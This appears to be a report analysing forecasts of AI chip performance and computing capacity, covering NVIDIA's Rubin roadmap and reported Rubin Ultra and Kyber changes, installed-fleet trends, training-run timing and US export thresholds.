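An exponential trend has no limit, so some forecasters start from physical limits instead. *Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022), a study for Epoch AI, combined two models based on about 1,900 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. The first predicted a GPU's speed from its features, of which transistor size and the number of cores mattered most. The second predicted how those features would change as transistors approached the smallest possible size.

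"Predicting GPU Performance" forecast that GPUs would stop improving between roughly 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, unless a new technology replaced today's transistors.

Rubin's 32-bit speed of 130 TFLOP/s is already 30% above the low end of that range, and the high end is 7.7 times Rubin's speed. NVIDIA's leading chip would reach the high end in 2033 if 32-bit speed grew 35% a year, the rate Epoch AI found, or in 2035 if it grew 26% a year, the rate for NVIDIA's leading chips since the V100. Both dates are this report's calculations, and both fall within the window that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave.

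Rubin therefore does not contradict the forecast as a whole, but it makes the lowest ceiling harder to defend. The ceiling of 100 TFLOP/s could still hold if it applied to single dies, because Rubin contains two dies with about 65 TFLOP/s each. But a per-die ceiling would be less useful, because buyers can use a two-die package as one GPU.

The larger problem is again the number format. Rubin's 16-bit speed is four times the upper ceiling, and its dense 4-bit speed is 35 times that ceiling. These speeds don't contradict the forecast, which covers only 32-bit arithmetic. However, developers have moved most of their work to tensor cores, where the limit on transistor size still applies but the ceiling in FLOP/s would be much higher. Predicting when AI chips will stop improving therefore requires an assumption about number formats as well as a forecast of physical limits.

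Unlike a fitted line, the method includes a reason for growth to end. Its transistor model could also prove wrong before 2035. If transistor density keeps rising past the assumed limit, or stalls well before it, the forecast is wrong regardless of peak speed. So far density is still rising, by about 60% from Blackwell to Rubin.

### NVIDIA's roadmap as a forecast

A company's roadmap, its published list of future products, can serve as a stepwise forecast because it gives a date and a size for each of the next few jumps in performance. The company also has information that a trend line doesn't include, such as which manufacturing process it has booked and how many dies it plans to join.

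NVIDIA's roadmap predicted Rubin well. In March 2025, NVIDIA promised the chip for the second half of 2026, and shipments began on time. Before the launch, TechSpot reported that a 72-package rack was planned to reach 3.6 exaFLOP/s (3,600 PFLOP/s) for 4-bit inference and 1.2 exaFLOP/s for 8-bit training, or 50 and 16.7 PFLOP/s per chip. The finished chip reaches 50 and 17.5 PFLOP/s, so the planned 8-bit speed was only 5% too low, while the exponential trend's 8-bit prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5.

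The specified memory bandwidth also changed during development. SemiAnalysis gave a pre-launch figure of 20.5 terabytes a second. NVIDIA's technical description from July 2026 gives up to 22, or 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, but the company's product page lists 19.2, or 2.4 times.

The comparison slightly favours the roadmap, because NVIDIA can adjust a design to meet its published target or choose which targets to publish. The rack figures TechSpot reported covered 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, where the gains were large, and left out 16-bit speed. NVIDIA also has commercial reasons to sound confident, since customers who expect a much better NVIDIA chip next year have less reason to move to AMD or Google. But data-centre builders plan power and cooling around these products years ahead, so repeated broken promises would be expensive.

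NVIDIA planned a larger chip, Rubin Ultra, for 2027. It would join four dies in one package, with 16 stacks of memory totalling a terabyte, and run 4-bit inference at 100 PFLOP/s, twice Rubin's speed. NVIDIA later showed a server tray with the four-die chip, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Demos Rubin Ultra Tray With 1TB HBM4E*. The chips were to go into Kyber, a new rack holding 144 packages instead of the 72 in the current Oberon rack. NVIDIA said a Kyber rack would deliver at least four times the performance of the existing design. Doubling both the number of packages and the speed of each would account for a fourfold increase.

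The same roadmap schedules Feynman, the generation after Rubin, for 2028. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis described early hints about the chip's design and a planned multi-rack Feynman system called NVL1152. No speed per chip has been published, so the roadmap doesn't show how much faster Feynman will be than Rubin.

The roadmap is also beginning to split by type of work. Deutscher (2026), in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*, reports that NVIDIA plans to ship a scientific version of Rubin in 2028 with more than 50,000 ordinary cores, up from about 28,000. After that, NVIDIA's best chip for simulations may not be its best chip for AI, in which case a single trend line could track only one of them.

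### Reports of changes to Rubin Ultra and Kyber

In mid-2026, reports from analysts and the trade press suggested that NVIDIA had changed both parts of the 2027 plan. NVIDIA has not confirmed these reports.

On 1 April, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that foundry planning for Rubin Ultra still centred on two dies. At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version because of concerns about manufacturing it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* notes that it is difficult to connect and cool four dies of nearly maximum size and 16 stacks of memory. The two-die version would have about half the planned speed, though NVIDIA could still raise the speed somewhat by other means.

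A few days later, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, from 2027 to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to the midplane, a circuit board that connects the trays of GPUs to the switches behind them. Trade analyses describe a 78-layer board with an area of nearly one square metre. The board avoids the need for more than 20,000 cables, but signals weaken as a board gains layers.

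NVIDIA had also prepared a substitute that placed two Oberon racks back to back, but SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA dropped it after large customers objected to the design and the work of operating it. A larger system that links eight racks optically may also come late or in small numbers. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, also citing SemiAnalysis, adds that the optical switch chips it needs will not be ready until the Feynman generation.

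NVIDIA responded only, "Our roadmap is intact," and did not tell Tom's Hardware whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. In mid-July, Jensen Huang said reports of a delay to Vera Rubin, the platform built around the current chip, were "not true". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* notes that Huang did not address Kyber, and that the company's statement could be accurate even if the launch dates had moved.

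The denial about Rubin has held up, since NVIDIA was selling the chip in quantity by the autumn. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* had also reported in July that the Kyber problem did not affect the current Rubin systems. But there are signs of tight supply. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that in late November the bank Nomura moved part of its forecast for Rubin deliveries from 2026 to 2027, citing production constraints among its reasons.

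As of early December 2026, NVIDIA does not appear to have confirmed or denied the two-die design or the new date for Kyber. The reports are credible because they agree with each other and describe specific engineering problems, but most of the coverage repeats the reporting of one firm, SemiAnalysis. The main separate evidence is the earlier Taiwanese report, which covers only the number of dies.

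### The trend line and the roadmap for 2027

Because of the dispute over Rubin Ultra, the two forecasting methods give different predictions for late 2027. With Rubin added to the fit, the 16-bit growth rate falls from 49% to 47% a year, and the trend predicts 6.6 PFLOP/s for October 2027. The four-die chip would have reached 8 PFLOP/s if it had doubled Rubin's speed in every format. A two-die chip with no other improvement would stay at Rubin's 4 PFLOP/s.

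| Source of the forecast | 16-bit speed in October 2027 (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Exponential through six chips | 6.6 |
| Original four-die plan | 8 |
| Reported two-die design | about 4 |

These are this report's own calculations, and the last two rows assume that NVIDIA changes only the number of dies. If SemiAnalysis is right, the original roadmap will be too high by a factor of 2 and the exponential by a factor of 1.65. The exponential would be closer only because it predicts a smaller gain. For performance to return to the exponential trend in October 2028, Feynman would then need to be about 2.4 times as fast as Rubin at 16-bit precision.

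However, silicon can still improve when the package gets smaller. Two two-die chips contain as much silicon as one four-die chip, and TrendForce reported that TSMC's planned wafer volumes had not changed. Tom's Hardware expects the smaller chip to cost less. Speed per package could therefore fall to half of what was planned while speed per die, or per dollar, stayed much closer to the plan. The delay to Kyber limits how many GPUs can work together over the fastest links, but it doesn't slow the individual GPUs.

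A forecaster predicting the speed of NVIDIA's next chip should start from the roadmap, then allow for the product being late or smaller than planned. Rubin arrived on time and close to its announced speed, Blackwell arrived at least one quarter late, and Rubin Ultra may arrive with half its planned speed. NVIDIA has announced no dates or speeds for chips after Feynman, so a forecaster has to return to an average growth rate for those.

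## When the steps matter for forecasts of AI computing power

Forecasts of AI computing power usually cover the total for a training run, a data centre or the whole world. These totals rise more smoothly than the speed of the leading chip, because buyers switch to new chips gradually and keep buying more of them. Treating chip speed as a smooth trend adds an error of about four months at most to the predicted date of a milestone in training compute. The steps in chip speed matter more to a developer deciding whether to wait for the next chip, and to a government that limits the speed of single chips.

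### Gradual production and mixed fleets

A new chip takes about a year to replace the old one in NVIDIA's sales. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, H100 sales rose through 2023 while A100 sales fell, and NVIDIA was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, a year after the first Blackwell deliveries.

The table shows how this spreads out the jumps. It uses H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. The averages are original calculations from Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates and leave out the chip versions NVIDIA made for China.

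| Quarter | Fastest NVIDIA chip on sale (H100 = 1) | Average NVIDIA chip sold (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Q3 2022 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Q1 2023 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Q4 2023 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q4 2024 | 2.53 | 1.35 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.53 | 1.94 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.53 | 2.34 |

NVIDIA's sales took about five quarters to shift from the A100 to the H100. The average performance of the chips sold then stayed flat for most of 2024, so it still rises in steps, though each step is gradual. The timing is approximate because Epoch AI infers sales from revenue and prices and spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over the calendar dates it covers.

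The mix of installed chips changes more slowly still. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips supplied 3% of the computing power of all installed NVIDIA chips in early 2023, 49% a year later and 77% at the end of 2024. For this report, we estimated the average speed of installed chips, counting from the V100 onwards, by dividing each generation's total computing power by the speed of its leading chip to get a rough number of chips. The average was about 150 TFLOP/s at the end of 2020, 210 in 2021, 260 in 2022, 360 in 2023 and 620 in 2024. It grew by at least 25% every year, including years in which NVIDIA's fastest chip did not improve.

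NVIDIA also tends to sell more chips while their speed is flat. From the last quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, the number it sold rose 2.3-fold, while their average speed fell because of slower chips for China. Over the following year, the number fell by 3%, but the computing power sold rose 2.9-fold as buyers moved to Blackwell. Part of this alternation comes from counting packages instead of dies, whose number grew more steadily. A Blackwell package holds two dies, so NVIDIA sold 1.8 times as many dies as a year earlier, and computing power per die rose only 1.6-fold.

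### AI supercomputers

The steps should be easier to see in a single large system than in the world's fleet, because a single system mixes fewer kinds of chip. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they opened.

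The speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Speed per chip grew faster than the cited rate of 1.38-fold a year for AI chips in general, probably because the largest systems use the best chips.

Successive chip generations dominated the systems in the dataset. The V100 supplied more than 90% of their performance from 2019 to 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed 50% by July 2024. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Google's TPUs are under-represented.

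The growth rate depends on whether we measure the top ten or the record holder. In January 2019 the record holder was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. The number of chips rose 7.2-fold and the speed of each chip 7.9-fold, so total computing speed rose 57-fold. By our calculation, the record grew only 1.9-fold a year, because Summit was far above the trend when it opened.

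Pilz and colleagues extend the fitted trends to project a leading system in June 2030 with two million chips and 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. That requires 10 PFLOP/s per chip, or 2.5 times Rubin's speed. One more generation with the usual speedup would be enough if it arrived by then, so the forecast depends on when that generation arrives as well as on the average growth rate.

Computing capacity at large sites also rises in steps when operators install more chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its data, xAI's Colossus doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025 because xAI installed more chips, not a faster generation. A forecast for one site can therefore have timing errors that don't come from assuming a smooth chip trend.

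### Total computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It fitted an exponential to the computing power that the major chip designers sold each quarter. If sales grow at a constant rate, the accumulated total eventually grows at the same rate.

The next table breaks down the total by chip generation. The sums are this report's own calculations and cover sales from 2022 to late 2025, though data for the last quarter are incomplete for several makers.

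| Generation | H100-equivalents sold (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 6.4 | 35% |
| NVIDIA Hopper | 4.6 | 26% |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.1 | 12% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.7 | 9% |
| All others | 3.2 | 18% |

Among NVIDIA's chips, Blackwell supplied 56% of the computing power, Hopper 41% and Ampere 3%. No generation from any maker supplied more than about a third of the world total, so a delay to one chip has a limited effect on that total.

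The steps still have an effect, however. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. It suggested that they might reflect a lull between generations, because NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

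Transitions between chip generations also show up in other makers' shipments. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% faster than in the previous quarter.

### How far a smooth trend misdates a milestone

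Suppose a forecaster wants to know when training compute will reach a certain level. Compute grows by a factor of G a year on average, chip speed jumps by a factor of k, and everything else grows smoothly. As shown earlier, a trend line that crosses each jump halfway up is off by at most half of log k. It covers that distance in

log k / (2 log G) years

If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a 2.5-fold step equals 7.7 months of growth, so a milestone date read from the smooth line is at most 3.8 months too early or too late. The average error over all possible milestones is half of that, or 1.9 months.

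The steps matter more for quantities that grow slowly. The table applies the formula to several growth rates, including Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The last row assumes a 2.5-fold step every 2.5 years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth time equal to a 2.5-fold step | Largest date error |
|---|---|---|---|
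| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |
| Training compute, frontier models | 4.2× | 7.7 months | 3.8 months |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 9.2 months | 4.6 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 12 months | 6 months |
| Leading chip | 1.44× | 30 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes that all buyers switch at once. If generations arrive T years apart, the switch takes D years, and log speed rises steadily during the switch, the largest error is multiplied by 1 − D/T. The H100 took about 15 months to take over NVIDIA's sales, which is half of a 30-month gap between generations. The largest error for training compute would then be 1.9 months.

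It also assumes a constant growth rate, and a slowdown would make the steps matter more. If training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and the largest error would rise to 5.4 months.

In forecasts that look a few years ahead, uncertainty about average growth matters as much as the steps. If training compute grew at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, a milestone expected in three years would arrive about three months late. At the high end, it would arrive about two months early. Even the choice between 36% and 50% annual growth in chip speed shifts a milestone expected in five years by about four months.

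The steps are also a secondary source of uncertainty in a forecast of how many models will pass a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. At that pace, a shift of 3.8 months in either direction changes the second figure to about 21 or 43. Epoch AI's scenarios for investment and the number of developers give a wider range, from about 10 to 80.

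### Whether to start a training run or wait

A developer with a fixed budget and deadline can buy chips now and train for longer, or wait for better chips and train for less time. In the "longest training run" argument, this trade-off sets an upper limit on how long a run should last.

Let the deadline be D years away, and let the developer start after s years. If the computing power a dollar buys grows smoothly at a rate g, the total computation is proportional to

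(D − s)e^(gs)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a run length, D − s, of 1/g. A longer run would have done better to start later. With hardware price-performance improving 1.35-fold a year, g is 0.30 per year and the limit is 40 months.

Better algorithms shorten the limit, because a run that starts later can use them from the beginning. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, which raises g to 1.40 and shortens the limit to 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. It also estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On these trends, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

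Epoch AI says the argument assumes smooth progress, but does not expect hardware steps to change its conclusions much. This expectation is reasonable for the average limit, since hardware accounts for only about a fifth of g. It is less helpful to a developer who knows that a new chip is coming.

Suppose a new chip will arrive in six months and give k times as much computing power per dollar. Starting now gives D months of training on the old chip, while waiting gives the equivalent of k(D − 6) months. Waiting is better if

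D > 6k/(k − 1)

The B200 has 2.53 times the H100's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI uses prices of $37,000 for the B200 and $25,000 for the H100, so k, the gain in speed per dollar, is about 1.7 and the break-even deadline is 14.5 months. Under the smooth rule for hardware, the developer should start now for any deadline less than 40 months away, so the two rules conflict for deadlines between 14.5 and 40 months. Just after a release, with the next chip 30 months away, the break-even deadline is about six years, so there is almost never a reason to wait for hardware.

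If algorithms also improve threefold a year, waiting six months gains another factor of 1.7, and the break-even deadline falls to nine months. With better algorithms but no new chip, it would be 14 months. These calculations are original to this report and ignore any advantage of releasing a model early.

Waiting is also risky because the chip may be released late. With a deadline 18 months away and no progress in algorithms, waiting for the chip gives 14% more computation if it arrives on time, but 15% less if it is three months late. The developer can reduce this risk by starting on old chips and adding new ones during the run, which Epoch AI considers possible with engineering effort.

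In 2023, student researchers mentored by Epoch AI staff tested the argument on 95 past training runs and found little sign that developers make this trade-off. The average run used a GPU released 2.5 years earlier, which meant losing about half the computing power per dollar. Larger and longer runs used equally old hardware. Most runs were also too short for a delay to make a new chip available. Several practitioners told the students that they did not plan this way, partly because large jumps in hardware are hard to predict.

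The students also objected that developers keep their chips after a run. A chip bought late in one project is still valuable for the next, so waiting has a smaller downside than the argument assumes. They concluded that the argument describes developers' decisions badly but that most of its upper limits are still plausible. The longest run in their data lasted six months, exceeding only the tightest limit, 5.4 months.

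Later evidence also shows developers training frontier models on old hardware. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Developers may use old chips simply because they already own them, so this does not show that waiting for new ones is never worthwhile. But it suggests that access to chips and pressure to release models usually determine when training starts, with the next chip generation as one consideration among several.

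### Export rules for single chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. One measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in its number format.

By this measure the V100 scores about 2,000, the A100 5,000 and the H100 15,800. A limit anywhere between 5,000 and 15,800 would cover the same NVIDIA generations, but whether it covered AMD's MI250X, which scores about 6,100, would depend on where in that range it was set. The trend line fitted earlier to NVIDIA's chips from the V100 to the B300 passes 10,000 around September 2021. No NVIDIA chip passed that level until the H100 came out a year later.

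A regulator who expects smooth growth could therefore be surprised when a limit that had no effect for a year covers a maker's entire new generation of chips. For setting such a limit, the roadmap for the next chip is more useful than the average growth rate.

Makers also design chips to fit US export limits. To comply with the first version of the rules, NVIDIA sold the A800 and H800, which Epoch AI counts as equal in computing speed to the A100 and H100. After the US government banned the export of both to China in October 2023, NVIDIA introduced the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed. The fastest NVIDIA chip that Chinese buyers could legally import became much slower while the technology continued to improve.

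IFP, an American policy think tank, calculated in its analysis of H200 exports that the H100 and H200 had almost ten times the TPP allowed by the thresholds then in force, which implies a threshold of about 1,600. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, so it could be sold to China only because the rules also depended on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The US government extended the controls to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. These decisions changed what buyers in China could get far more abruptly than any chip release did.

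### A forecast with constant chip growth

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, ignores the steps, so it can be used to test that approach. In April 2025, Dean assumed that the computing power of a given area of silicon would grow 1.35-fold a year and that the area produced would grow 1.65-fold, so the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million by the end of 2027.

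The first projection was close. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to 18.1 million, but omit most of NVIDIA's sales from the last quarter of 2025. If every maker kept selling at its third-quarter rate, the year-end total was about 20.4 million, and capacity reached Dean's projected 18 million about two months early.

However, two errors in Dean's forecast partly cancelled out. Dean estimated the total at the end of 2024 as 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's data give about 6.9 million, a figure that leaves out some older chips. Dean also expected capacity to grow 2.1-fold during 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled.

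The assumption of steady chip improvement seems to have caused little of the error. Dean expected average computing power per unit of silicon area to rise 1.36-fold from 2024 to 2025. NVIDIA's computing power per die rose 1.6-fold between the third quarters of those years, but mostly because the company sold fewer H20s. Excluding variants for the Chinese market, computing power per die rose 1.25-fold. Dean also measured by area, so Blackwell's second die counted as additional production, which removed much of the step from the chip trend.

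Production volume explains more of the difference. Excluding the Chinese variants, NVIDIA sold 2.4 times as many dies in the third quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, while Dean expected the industry's total area to grow by a factor of 1.64 over the year.

Dean's projection for the end of 2026 looks too low. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity grows at that rate through 2026, it will end the year at about 53 million H100-equivalents, a third more than Dean projected.

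Dean's forecast for Rubin, by contrast, was too high. Dean expected 6 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, 50% more than the actual 4, partly because of an expected 1.2-fold increase in die size. But Epoch AI measures capacity at 8 bits, where one Rubin chip equals 8.8 H100s, compared with only four at 16 bits. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, the measured growth in world capacity will therefore depend heavily on the number format, even if every estimate of chip sales is correct.
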